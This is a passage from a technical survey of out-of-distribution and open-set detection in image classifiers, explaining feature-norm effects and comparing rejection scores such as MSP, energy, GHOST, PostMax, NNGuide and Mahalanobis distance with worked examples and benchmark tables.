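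The dependence follows from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss. At each step, the feature vector F(x) of an input x changes in proportion to

−(sum over training images m of K(x, x_m) g_m)

Here g_m is the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature vector of training image m, so −g_m is the direction in which the loss pushes that vector. K(x, x_m) measures how much a weight change that moves the features of x_m also moves the features of x. If K(x, x_m) is small for every training image, the features of x hardly move during training.

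The simplest case is a network that multiplies its input by a matrix, F(x) = Wx. K is then the inner product of the two inputs. Suppose training on the single image (1, 0) moves its feature vector by 10 units. The input (0.6, 0.8) has an inner product of 0.6 with the training image, so its feature vector moves 6 units in the same direction. The input (0, 1) has an inner product of 0, so its feature vector doesn't move. With several classes, the feature vector of an input that resembles training images from different classes is pushed in different directions, and these pushes may partly cancel.

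Huang and colleagues checked this by training a small network on handwritten digits. The features of digits and clothing images started out indistinguishable, but those of the digits moved faster and the two groups soon separated. In a face recognition network, features seemed to lie farther from the starting point the more an image resembled a good photograph of a face. Non-faces were closest, followed by low-quality faces and then high-quality ones.

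This account fits one detail of the experiment by Vaze and colleagues better than the argument about hard images does. The feature vectors of known and unknown classes started at similar lengths, and the known ones then grew more, while the unknown ones did not shrink. The account also gives a reason to expect difficulty with similar classes, because the feature vector of an unknown bird that resembles the training birds will grow along with theirs.

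Under this account, however, unknown features gather near the starting point, which may not be the origin. If the starting point is (3, 4), an unknown input that stays there has length 5, and so does a known input that training has moved to (0, 5). The norm doesn't distinguish them, but the distance from the starting point does, since it is 0 for the unknown input and about 3.2 for the known one.

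Huang and colleagues therefore score each input by its distance from the starting point, which they call the feature space singularity. They estimate this point by averaging the trained network's features for images of random noise. The full method, which combines distances from several layers, raised AUROC by about five points over other methods on two large sets of face images. The unfamiliar images in these two tests were blurry faces and video frames, so most of this evidence concerns image quality rather than new classes. The researchers also used 1,000 unfamiliar images per test to choose the layer weights.

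### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis, that networks detect unseen classes by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones, may also explain the shorter vectors. If each entry of the feature vector responds to a pattern that helped tell the known classes apart, an object from a new class will contain fewer of those patterns. Fewer entries will be large, so the vector will be shorter and the logits lower.

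The researchers who proposed the hypothesis first counted the large entries in each image's feature vector. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes averaged about ten entries above 1, and images of the other four classes averaged about six. Images of the known classes had more entries above every threshold except the very lowest.

They then asked which features account for the lower logits. They trained a classifier on eight classes of objects, including boats, dogs and trains, and used seven others, including buses, cats and sofas, as unknown classes. To find the features that respond to the object and not to its background, they blurred the object in each image and recorded which entries of the feature vector changed. For each unknown image, they could then calculate how much each kind of feature contributed to the drop in its logit below the average for the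 predicted class.

For the image with the lowest maximum logit, about 83% of the drop came from object features that normally raise the logit but were weak or absent. Features that lower the logit when present contributed less than 2%. Across all 857 unknown images, the missing object features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. This is the most direct support for the hypothesis, although the classifier's AUROC on this test was only 67%.

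The hypothesis implies that a known object will look unknown if something hides its familiar features. The researchers tested this by blurring the objects in the known images and leaving the unknown images alone. AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, close to chance. The hypothesis also implies that an unfamiliar animal photographed with a dog is likely to go undetected, because the dog supplies all the features that the network needs for a high logit.

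Another test compared training on ten known CIFAR-100 classes alone with training on those ten plus 80 others, and the remaining ten classes served as unknowns. The extra classes raised AUROC from 76% to 89%, even though the score used only the logits of the ten known classes. The entries of the feature vectors became larger on average, and unknown images still had fewer large entries than known images. The hypothesis predicts the gain in AUROC because more classes require more varied features, but such features would probably also help under the other explanations.

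### The norm as the confidence of a hidden classifier

Park and colleagues derive the pattern from the structure of the network. Their argument uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, instead of the Euclidean length.

For any hidden layer, Park and colleagues write the final logits as a matrix times that layer's features. In the last hidden layer, the rows of the matrix are the class weight vectors. The researchers then replace every positive number in the matrix with +1 and every other number with −1. The result is a cruder classifier that adds some of the features and subtracts the rest. They call it a hidden classifier because nobody trained it separately.

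Suppose an input has the features (3, 0, 2, 0) and the weight vector of its class has the signs (+, −, +, −). The hidden logit of that class is 3 − 0 + 2 − 0 = 5, which equals the L1 norm of the features because they are nonzero exactly where the signs are positive. For a second class with the signs (−, +, +, −), the hidden logit is −3 + 0 + 2 − 0 = −1.

Training tends to produce this match between an input's active features and the signs of its class. Park and colleagues prove that as the match becomes exact, the L1 norm converges to the largest hidden logit. In a five-layer network they trained on CIFAR-10, both the mismatch and the difference between the norm and the hidden logit shrank. The norm of a known input therefore measures confidence, as the maximum logit does.

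The explanation for unknown inputs relies on earlier theory that, under certain conditions, classifiers are less confident about unfamiliar inputs. This result alone doesn't guarantee a short feature vector. In the example, the features (2, 2, 2, 2) give a hidden logit of 0 for both classes, so the hidden classifier has no confidence in either, but their L1 norm is 8, compared with 5 for the known input. The norm is always at least as large as the hidden logit, so a vector can be long even when confidence is low if its active features don't match any class.

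The negative-aware norm is meant to catch such inputs. In a ReLU network, the ordinary norm records how strongly features are active but not how many are switched off. Known inputs tend to switch off more features than unfamiliar ones do. Park and colleagues therefore divide by the number of active features:

negative-aware norm = (sum of the absolute values of the features) / (number of features above zero)

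The known input in the example scores 5/2 = 2.5 and the unknown one 8/4 = 2, so the order is now right.

The table shows what the division adds. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, and the CIFAR-10 network is a smaller ResNet-18. The unfamiliar images come from several other datasets.

| Training data | Score | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1 norm | 92.4% | 43.0% |
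| CIFAR-10 | Negative-aware norm | 94.9% | 30.1% |
| ImageNet | L1 norm | 58.0% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet | Negative-aware norm | 92.3% | 31.6% |

On ImageNet, the negative-aware norm did better on average than the maximum logit (90.1%), although distance-based methods were much better at recognising images of textures. The plain norm separated familiar from unfamiliar images well on CIFAR-10 but was only slightly better than chance on ImageNet, where almost all the information lay in the number of active features. An explanation of short vectors that fits the small CIFAR-10 network may therefore explain little about the large ImageNet one.

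### Where the explanations differ

Park and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ordinary class labels, random labels, a separate label for each image, or the same label for every image. Training made the feature norm better at detecting unfamiliar images in every case except the last, where the network had no classes to tell apart. With random labels, however, the norm separated unfamiliar images only from the training images, not from new images of the same kinds.

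Park and colleagues take this as support for the hidden classifier, whose proof doesn't depend on what the labels mean. The other explanations are also consistent with the result. A network that has memorised random labels has no reliable direction for a new image of a dog, and it has learned no features that dogs in general share. In the account by Huang and colleagues, the new image resembles training images with conflicting labels, so the pushes it receives tend to cancel. The experiment shows that a network can have a norm gap without learning object categories. But the gap helps with new images only if images that share a label have something in common.

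An input that combines the features of two known classes would better distinguish these explanations. Suppose cats produce the features (4, 4, 0, 0) and dogs (0, 0, 4, 4), both with a Euclidean length of about 5.7. Under the familiarity hypothesis, an unknown animal with all the features of both would produce (4, 4, 4, 4), with a length of 8, because nothing familiar is missing. The argument from hard images instead predicts a short vector, because the network can't tell which class is right. The experiments described above don't isolate such inputs.

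Known inputs seem to activate a few features strongly and leave many off, while unknown inputs activate many features weakly. This pattern fits both the familiarity hypothesis, that unknown inputs have fewer strong activations, and Park and colleagues' finding that they have more activations above zero. Whether it makes the unknown vectors shorter depends on how weak and how numerous their active features are, so the gap in length could easily vary from one network to another.

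### Measurements in larger and newer networks

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the distribution of feature values for ImageNet images and unfamiliar images. In ResNet-50, the values for ImageNet images resemble the positive half of a normal distribution, while those for unfamiliar images resemble the positive half of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and a longer tail. The feature vectors of unfamiliar images may therefore have many entries near zero and a few very large ones. Because the Euclidean norm squares every entry, the few large ones can offset the many small ones. In ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, the values for both groups look roughly normal.

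*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to the way many networks compute the feature vector. Each entry is the average of a map that records how strongly one feature responds at each position in the image. The maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have an average of 2, so the average doesn't distinguish a strong response in one place from a weak response everywhere. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between familiar images and images of textures was consistently larger for the maximum of each map than for its average.

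In EfficientNet-B0, a newer design, the average of each feature map hardly separated ImageNet images from textures, but the maximum and spread of its values separated them clearly. Hassan and colleagues suggest that newer activation functions, which don't cut off negative values as sharply as ReLU does, make the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Differences in how networks rescale their activations between layers may also contribute. In such a network, the maps just before the feature vector still contain information that an input is unfamiliar, but averaging removes much of it.

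Yu and colleagues found that the norm from an earlier block of layers can be a better indicator of unfamiliar inputs than the norm from the last block. However, in *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that in some large networks, natural images from unknown classes often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, while random noise tended to have short ones.

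## Rejection scores that use the feature norm

A rejection score that rises with the length of the feature vector works well if unknown inputs have shorter vectors than known ones. In networks where that pattern is weak or reversed, the same score can make rejection worse. The simplest scores differ in how strongly they depend on length, which explains many of the differences in their results.

### Four simple scores

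Besides the MSP (the largest class probability) and the MLS (the largest logit), the feature norm |f| can serve as a score on its own. A fourth option is the energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2020:

energy score = log(sum of e^(logit of k) over all known classes k)

The energy itself is the negative of this number, so a familiar input has low energy and a high energy score. The sum in the formula is also the denominator of the softmax function, and taking the logarithm of the MSP therefore gives

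energy score = MLS − log(MSP)

Since the MSP is at least 1/K for K known classes, the energy score exceeds the MLS by at most log K, which is about 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for 1,000. When the MSP is close to 1, the two scores are almost equal.

Suppose a layer has no bias, and a feature vector's norm grows from zero while its direction stays fixed and its largest logit is positive. The MLS grows in proportion to the norm. The energy score starts at log K and approaches the MLS. The MSP starts at 1/K and levels off just below 1, so it responds to the norm when the norm is small but barely changes when it is large.

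For example, three known classes have weight vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart. Input A has a feature vector of length 10, turned 10 degrees from class 1 towards class 2. Input B's feature vector points the same way but has length 4. Input C's feature vector has length 10 and lies 55 degrees from class 1, almost halfway to class 2.

| Input | Norm | Logits | MSP | MLS | Energy score |
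|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.85, −3.42, −6.43 | above 0.9999 | 9.85 | 9.85 |
| B | 4 | 3.94, −1.37, −2.57 | 0.994 | 3.94 | 3.95 |
| C | 10 | 5.74, 4.23, −9.96 | 0.82 | 5.74 | 5.94 |

An MLS threshold of 5 accepts A and C but rejects B. An MSP threshold of 0.9 accepts A and B but rejects C. Rejecting B with the MSP would take a threshold above 0.994, which would also reject many known inputs whose direction is only slightly ambiguous. The norm alone can't distinguish C from A, because both have a norm of 10.

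Vaze and colleagues write that softmax cancels the information in the feature norm. In this example, softmax only compresses it, since A still gets a higher MSP than B. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a small gap between A and B does not lower it by itself. The important difference is that the MSP ranks B above C, while the MLS and the energy score rank C above B. The MLS is the better choice if most unknown inputs have short vectors like B, and the MSP is better if most lie between classes like C.

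A long vector can also make up for a poor direction. At 55 degrees from class 1, a vector of length 17.2 would have the same MLS as A.

### The gain from using logits

Measuring what the norm adds requires comparing the scores on networks trained the same way. Vaze and colleagues did this in 2021 with the standard small network and an improved training recipe. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over five splits into known and unknown classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers.

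| Dataset | MSP | MLS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| SVHN | 96.0 | 97.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR+10 | 95.6 | 97.9 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR+50 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 2.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 82.7 | 83.0 | 0.3 |

The MLS did better on every dataset, by 1.7 points on average. On CIFAR-10, the feature norm alone also worked remarkably well as a score, so much of the advantage there probably came from the norm. The gain was close to zero on TinyImageNet, the only dataset for which the improved recipe included label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence. Label smoothing probably isn't the whole explanation, because the gain was also small (0.7 points) in a simpler recipe without it.

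### Why AUROC and OSCR can disagree

With the simpler recipe, Vaze and colleagues trained the network on TinyImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, using only basic image augmentation. Its closed-set accuracy was 64.3%. Switching from the MSP to the MLS raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered OSCR from 51.4% to 50.7%. They suggest that removing the effect of the norm makes the scores more separable in a way that benefits OSCR.

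The definitions of the two metrics allow a more detailed answer. If a is the closed-set accuracy, then, leaving ties aside,

OSCR = a × P(correct)

AUROC = a × P(correct) + (1 − a) × P(wrong)

P(correct) is the probability that a correctly labelled known input scores higher than a random unknown one, and P(wrong) is the same probability for a mislabelled known input. Only AUROC includes the mislabelled inputs.

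Solving for the two probabilities shows where the gains and losses occurred. The table gives the solutions for TinyImageNet and for P2 and P3, two ImageNet tests by van den Bergh and colleagues on which the network's closed-set accuracy was 74.0% and 85.7%, respectively. The last two columns are approximate because they were calculated from rounded results.

| Test | Score | AUROC | OSCR | P(correct) | P(wrong) |
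|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | MSP | 68.9 | 51.4 | 80% | 49% |
| TinyImageNet | MLS | 69.6 | 50.7 | 79% | 53% |
| P3 | MSP | 86.4 | 78.1 | 91% | 58% |
| P3 | MLS | 87.7 | 77.9 | 91% | 69% |
| P2 | MSP | 80.1 | 64.9 | 88% | 58% |
| P2 | MLS | 87.8 | 68.5 | 93% | 74% |

On TinyImageNet and P3, the whole AUROC gain came from known inputs that the network misclassified. Input C shows how this can happen. Suppose B is unknown and C is a known input from class 2 that the network assigns to class 1. The MLS ranks C above B, which raises AUROC but leaves OSCR unchanged. If B is instead a correctly classified known input and C is unknown, the MLS still ranks C above B, and both metrics fall. On P2, the MLS improved the ranking of both correctly classified and misclassified inputs, so both metrics rose.

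On P3, the MLS did worse than the MSP, and the gap was larger at strict thresholds. When the threshold let through only 1% of unknown inputs, the system accepted and correctly labelled 21.4% of known inputs with the MSP and 14.6% with the MLS.

Whether this drawback matters depends on what happens to rejected inputs. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that rejecting a known-class input that the classifier mislabels may be useful in practice, since the wrong label would probably cause errors later. Where that is the case, the additional AUROC from mislabelled inputs has little value.

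### GHOST compares an input with its predicted class

The MLS, the energy score and the norm alone all rate a longer feature vector as more likely to come from a known class. The Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique (GHOST), from the 2025 paper of that name, instead measures how far each feature of an input is from its usual value in the predicted class. A vector that is too long or too short can therefore be a sign of an unseen class.

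GHOST works on an already trained network and needs no unknown examples:

1. Pass the training images through the network and keep the feature vectors of those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of every feature.
3. For a new input, find the class with the largest logit.
4. For each feature, compute the z-score, which is the distance from the class mean in standard deviations, and add up the z-scores.
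5. Divide the largest logit by this sum.

In formulas, with d running over the features,

s = sum over d of |f_d − μ_d| / σ_d

GHOST score = MLS / s

The second step amounts to fitting a Gaussian to each class. GHOST uses a diagonal covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies but not how features vary together. The method therefore stores two numbers per feature and class, or about 2.6 million for a network with 1,280 features and 1,000 classes.

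Suppose the predicted class has the weight vector (1, 1, 0), feature means of (5, 5, 1) and standard deviations of (1, 1, 0.5).

| Input | Features | Norm | MLS | Sum of z-scores | GHOST score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (5.5, 4, 1.25) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 2 | 4.75 |
| Long unknown | (6, 6, 4) | 9.4 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Short unknown | (2.5, 2.5, 1) | 3.7 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The MLS ranks the long unknown input first. GHOST ranks it well below the known input, mostly because of the third feature, which has no effect on the logit but is six standard deviations from its usual value.

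Like OpenMax, GHOST compares inputs with class means. OpenMax relies on the most distant training images, so a few mislabelled images can distort it. GHOST instead uses all correctly classified images and has no settings to choose.

The GHOST score does not always decrease with distance from the class mean, because the logit may grow with distance too. The *GHOST* paper presents the score as decreasing, which would limit open space, but in the example, as a vector grows longer in the direction (1, 1, 0), its score levels off at 1 instead of falling to zero. GHOST rejects such remote points only if the threshold is above 1.

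### Results for GHOST

The main tests used two large networks trained on ImageNet, the vision transformer MAE-H and the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2-H. The unknown images came from the easy and hard ImageNet sets of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) and from two other collections. One of these is NINCO, whose creators checked each image for objects from ImageNet classes. The table gives the AUROC in percent for MAE-H.

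| Unknown images | Energy score | MLS | MSP | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB easy | 70 | 75 | 79 | 84 |
| SSB hard | 68 | 71 | 75 | 81 |
| NINCO | 74 | 79 | 83 | 91 |
| OpenImage-O | 77 | 82 | 87 | 95 |

Among the three simple scores, the MSP, which responds least to length, did best and the energy score did worst, the reverse of what the small networks would suggest. The energy score possibly did worst because it adds −log(MSP) to the MLS, which raises the score of inputs that resemble many classes at once. In the older network DenseNet-121, however, the MLS beat the MSP on the easy SSB set (79% against 77%) and on OpenImage-O (88% against 84%).

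GHOST also had a higher OSCR than the three simple scores on all four collections in both large networks. But on the easy SSB set with MAE-H, a score that compares each input with its nearest training images did better than GHOST in both AUROC (86%) and OSCR (77% against GHOST's 75%). That score's AUROC fell to 70% on the hard set. On ConvNeXtV2-H, the MSP did about as well as GHOST on two collections of scene photographs. GHOST gained little on DenseNet-121, where its AUROC on the easy SSB set was 77%, two points below the MLS.

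The developers attribute the weak DenseNet-121 result to features that don't follow a normal distribution. They tested every combination of feature and class for normality and, after correcting for the number of tests, rejected it for 8.3% of the combinations in DenseNet-121, 2.8% in MAE-H, 3.1% in ConvNeXtV2-H and 0.6% in Swin-T, another vision transformer. They consider about 3% consistent with chance at a 95% confidence level. But their correction limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%, so the roughly 36,000 rejections in MAE-H mostly reflect real departures from normality. GHOST evidently tolerates some departures, which makes sense because its score uses only means and standard deviations.

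### Differences between classes

A single threshold can affect the known classes very differently. The GHOST paper measures this by setting the threshold so that 10% of unknown inputs are accepted, computing the share of each known class's images that are accepted and labelled correctly, and dividing the standard deviation of these shares by their average. A value of 0.6 means that a class's share typically differs from the average by about 60% of that average.

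| Unknown images (MAE-H) | GHOST | MSP | MLS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB hard | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Part of this variation exists before any rejection, because closed-set accuracy also differs between classes. GHOST kept the variation close to that starting level over most of the range of thresholds, while the other scores increased it. With the MSP, the share of images that were both accepted and classified correctly stayed high as the threshold rose for the tenth of classes with the highest closed-set accuracy, but dropped quickly for the lowest tenth. An average over all classes would hide that many images from the lowest tenth are rejected as "unknown".

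GHOST reduces the variation because it compares each input with its own class. If one class normally has shorter feature vectors than another, its inputs aren't penalized for that. GHOST also had the advantage on DenseNet-121, with a value of 0.42 on the hard SSB set, compared with 0.71 for the MSP.

### PostMax divides by the norm

*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) observes that unknown inputs often have longer feature vectors than known ones in large ImageNet networks. Its example uses 20 images of one ImageNet class and 20 images from each of five unknown collections that a large vision transformer assigned to that class. The feature norm averaged 3.5 for the known images and 5.3 to 5.9 for the unknown collections. Raw logits were roughly 9 for the known images and 8 to 10 for the unknown ones, so they didn't separate the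 groups. After division by the norm, the logits averaged 2.64 for the known images and 1.49 to 1.84 for the unknown collections.

PostMax builds on this by dividing the largest logit of each correctly classified training image by the norm of its feature vector. It then fits these ratios with a generalized Pareto distribution, which statisticians use to model values above a high threshold. For a new input, PostMax computes the same ratio, and the score is the fraction of the fitted distribution below that ratio. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and all classes share one fitted distribution.

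In a layer without bias, the division removes the norm completely:

MLS / |f| = |w_c| cos(angle between w_c and f)

The ratio depends only on the direction of the feature vector and the length of the class weight vector. Inputs A and B from the first example both get a ratio of 0.985, while C gets 0.574. PostMax therefore rejects C but can't distinguish B from A, which is the opposite of what the norm alone does. In the GHOST example, the ratio is 1.37 for the known input, 1.28 for the long unknown one and 1.36 for the short unknown one, so it barely separates the short one from the known one.

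The fitted curve adds little to the ranking, because a higher ratio never gets a lower score. It is meant to make the score easier to interpret. A score of 0.3 means that about 30% of the correctly classified training images had lower ratios. Bahavan and colleagues describe the score as a calibrated probability, but it isn't the probability that the input is known, because PostMax uses no information about how common unknown inputs are or what they look like.

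On Hiera-H, another large vision transformer, PostMax had an AUROC of 86% on the easy SSB set, compared with 79% for the MSP and 72% for the MLS. On the hard set, which used a different collection of known test images, PostMax had 77%, the MSP 73% and the MLS 68%.

Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by the norm is wrong for a network in which unknown inputs have shorter vectors than known ones. They suggest a preliminary test to decide whether to multiply by the norm instead. This test needs some unknown examples and assumes that one rule fits all classes. Rabinowitz and colleagues, who include several of the PostMax developers, later disputed that assumption. They note that in one network, some known classes had shorter vectors than the unknown inputs and others had longer ones. They see the benefit of the division as an accidental side effect and recommend modelling each class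 separately.

Van den Bergh and colleagues compared the methods on identical networks, which they trained from scratch. The table gives the AUROC in percent. The ImageNet tests use a ResNet-50.

| Test | MLS | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 96.6 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet P1 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| ImageNet P2 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet P3 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.6 |

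The MLS did best on the small datasets. GHOST and PostMax mostly did best on ImageNet, but by no more than about a point. GHOST was especially weak on the small datasets when the threshold was strict. On CIFAR+10, with a threshold that let through 1% of unknown inputs, the system accepted and correctly labelled 28% of known inputs with GHOST and 73% with the MLS.

The length of unknown vectors alone does not easily explain the P3 result. In this ResNet-50, unknown inputs still tended to have shorter feature vectors than known ones, yet PostMax beat the MLS by a point. Removing the norm can apparently help even when the norm carries some useful information, perhaps because direction is more reliable for similar classes.

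### Setting a threshold without unknown examples

All of these methods produce a score, and the user still has to choose the threshold. Cruz and colleagues propose choosing it with stand-ins for the unknown classes, so as to maximise

open-set accuracy = α × (share of known inputs accepted and correctly labelled) + (1 − α) × (share of unknown inputs rejected)

Here α is usually the expected share of known inputs. In the example from the first section, with 20 known and 10 unknown inputs, α is 2/3. The best threshold is then 6, with an accuracy of 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 90% = 83%. If the user expects five unknown inputs for every known one, α is 1/6 and the best threshold is 8, with an accuracy of 95%. The best threshold therefore depends on how often unknown inputs will appear, even if the scores stay the same.

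Open-set accuracy also depends on which unseen classes are used to choose the threshold. When Cruz and colleagues chose thresholds with the easy SSB set and tested on the hard one, PostMax had an open-set accuracy of 63% on Hiera-H, against 67% for the MSP. PostMax still ranked the images better, with a higher AUROC on the same test, but its threshold fit the harder classes poorly.

Without stand-ins, the user can only control how many known inputs the system rejects. To do this, the user scores known images that the network didn't see in training and sets the threshold so that, for example, 95% of them pass, which for 1,000 images means just above the 50th-lowest score. With PostMax, the user can skip this step, because a threshold of 0.05 rejects about 5% of the correctly classified training images if the fitted curve is accurate. But new images may score lower than training images, so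 the share of new known images rejected could be higher.

This procedure doesn't limit how many unknown inputs pass. In the *GHOST* tests on MAE-H, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted the following shares of unknown ones:

| Unknown images | GHOST | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB easy | 58% | 65% | 63% |
| SSB hard | 62% | 75% | 74% |
| NINCO | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| OpenImage-O | 26% | 52% | 49% |

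Accepting 95% of known images also means accepting many that the network mislabels. The GHOST paper therefore proposes lowering the threshold only until the system reaches 95% of its closed-set accuracy. On the hard SSB set, this reduced the share of accepted unknown images to 53% for GHOST and 64% for the MSP and the MLS.

A separate threshold for each class would spread the rejections of known inputs more evenly, but it needs far more data. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a threshold that rejects 5% of a class would depend on its two or three lowest-scoring images.

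## Rejection scores that use direction and class distance

Input C from the previous section has a feature vector of the same length as that of the known input A, but it points between two classes, 55 degrees from class 1 and 65 degrees from class 2. A score that compares directions can detect such an input.

The simplest such score is the largest cosine between the feature vector and a class direction, which can be the class's weight vector or its average feature vector. With weight vectors, the scores in that example equal PostMax's ratios, which are 0.985 for A and the short input B, and 0.574 for C.

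Bendale and Boult warned that angular scores may not limit open space, because every point along a ray from the origin gets the same score. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), however, argue in *SpHOR* that scaling every feature vector to length 1 does limit open space, because it confines all inputs to the surface of a sphere. Both descriptions are correct, since the accepted region is a small cap on the sphere but an endless cone in the original feature space. The cone matters only if unknown inputs produce long vectors in the direction of a known class.

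### Nearest neighbours

A single direction is a crude summary of a class whose images vary a lot. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, instead compare each input with individual training images. They scale all feature vectors to length 1, store those of the training images, and measure the distance from a new input's vector to its k-th nearest stored vector. They reject the input if this distance exceeds a threshold set so that 95% of known inputs pass.

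Between vectors of length 1, distance is another way of expressing the angle:

squared distance = 2 − 2 cos(angle)

Whether this score rejects input C depends on how widely the known classes spread. If all training images of classes 1 and 2 lie within 15 degrees of their class direction, C is at least 40 degrees from all of them, a distance of 0.68, and is rejected. If class 1 has many images up to 50 degrees from its direction, C may be only 5 degrees from its nearest neighbours, a distance of 0.09, and is accepted as known.

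Sun and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with k = 50 and five collections of unfamiliar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the false-positive rate averaged 29%, compared with 38% for the energy score and 58% for the MSP.

### Checking class means against the logits

The nearest-class-mean score needs less storage because it keeps only the average feature vector of each class and measures the distance to the closest one. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* combines these distances with the classifier's output, because the two should favour the same class if the animal belongs to a known class.

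The method turns the distances into probabilities by applying softmax to their reciprocals, so that a close class gets a high probability. It then compares them with the usual softmax probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With n classes, the score is

agreement = (1 − divergence) × (1 − H_means / log₂ n) × (1 − H_logits / log₂ n)

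Here H is the entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the classes. The last two factors lower the score if either distribution has high entropy.

Suppose the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. If the distances to the class means are 0.2, 1 and 1, the distance-based probabilities are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the score is about 0.72. If the distances are 1, 0.2 and 1, the two distributions strongly favor different classes, and the score falls to about 0.11.

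In the experiments, a small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network learned to recognize either African or Swedish animals. The unknown species included zebras, giraffes and baboons.

| Score | AUROC, African animals | AUROC, Swedish animals |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| PostMax | 94.2% | 80.6% |
| NNGuide | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| ViM | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Agreement of means and logits | 93.4% | 95.4% |

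ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features stray from the directions in which known features usually vary. The paper recommends the agreement score for its consistency, since it ranks in the top three on both datasets. But ViM also ranks in the top three on both, and its results differ less between them. The agreement score beats the MSP by only 0.3 points on the African animals. The Swedish result is stronger evidence for the agreement score, though NNGuide did better there.

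### NNGuide

Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give an example where the known classes are cats and dogs. A fox falls into the narrow gap between them, where the classifier has its boundary and therefore low confidence. The fox may still be close enough to training images of both classes for a nearest-neighbour score to accept it. Far from all training images, the classifier is confident, but the nearest-neighbour score rejects the input because its neighbours are distant.

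NNGuide multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

NNGuide score = energy score × guidance

To compute the guidance, the method keeps a random 1% of the training images. For each one, it multiplies the image's energy score by the cosine between the image's feature vector and the new input's. The guidance is the average of the ten largest products. Weighting by the energy score makes the comparison rely mainly on training images that the network recognised with confidence.

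Suppose the stored images of each class point exactly in the class direction and have an energy score of 10. The guidance is then 9.85 for A and B, and 5.74 for C. Multiplying by the energy scores (9.85, 3.95 and 5.94) gives NNGuide scores of 97, 39 and 34. C's score falls from 60% of A's under the energy score alone to 35% under NNGuide. B stays at 40% because the guidance depends only on direction. NNGuide is therefore a hybrid that still depends on the norm through the energy score.

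On ImageNet, NNGuide lowered the false-positive rate of a ResNet-50 to 28%, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images, from 40% for the energy score and 43% for nearest neighbours. Multiplying the energy score by an ordinary nearest-neighbour similarity gave 34%, so NNGuide's weighting and averaging account for part of the gain. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the improvement over the energy score was less than two percentage points. Park, Jung and Teoh attribute this to the weaker network, since their method depends on both a good classifier and good features.

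### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance treats all directions in feature space alike. If a feature varies a lot within every known class, a large deviation in it means little, while the same deviation in a stable feature is suspicious. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced it as a score for unfamiliar inputs in 2018, and its current form works as follows:

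1. Compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each known class.
2. Subtract from every training image's feature vector the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It records how much each feature varies and how features vary together.
3. For a new input, compute the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

distance to class c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

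score = −(smallest distance over all classes)

If two features vary independently with variances 4 and 0.25, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance, and the same deviation in the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16. GHOST also scales deviations by their usual size, but separately for each class and without accounting for how features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance uses one covariance matrix for all classes, which assumes that every class is a Gaussian cloud of the same shape.

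Sun and colleagues compared it with nearest neighbours on their CIFAR-10 network. The table gives false-positive rates at 95% acceptance.

| Unfamiliar images | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28% | 9% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 19% | 68% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 25% | 6% |
| Textures | 27% | 23% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48% | 84% |
| Average | 29% | 38% |

They prefer nearest neighbours, which make no assumption about the shape of a class, and report that the features of each class failed a statistical test for normality. The Mahalanobis distance still did better on three of the five collections, but its average is worse because it did very badly on the other two.

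### Why Mahalanobis distance accepts short vectors

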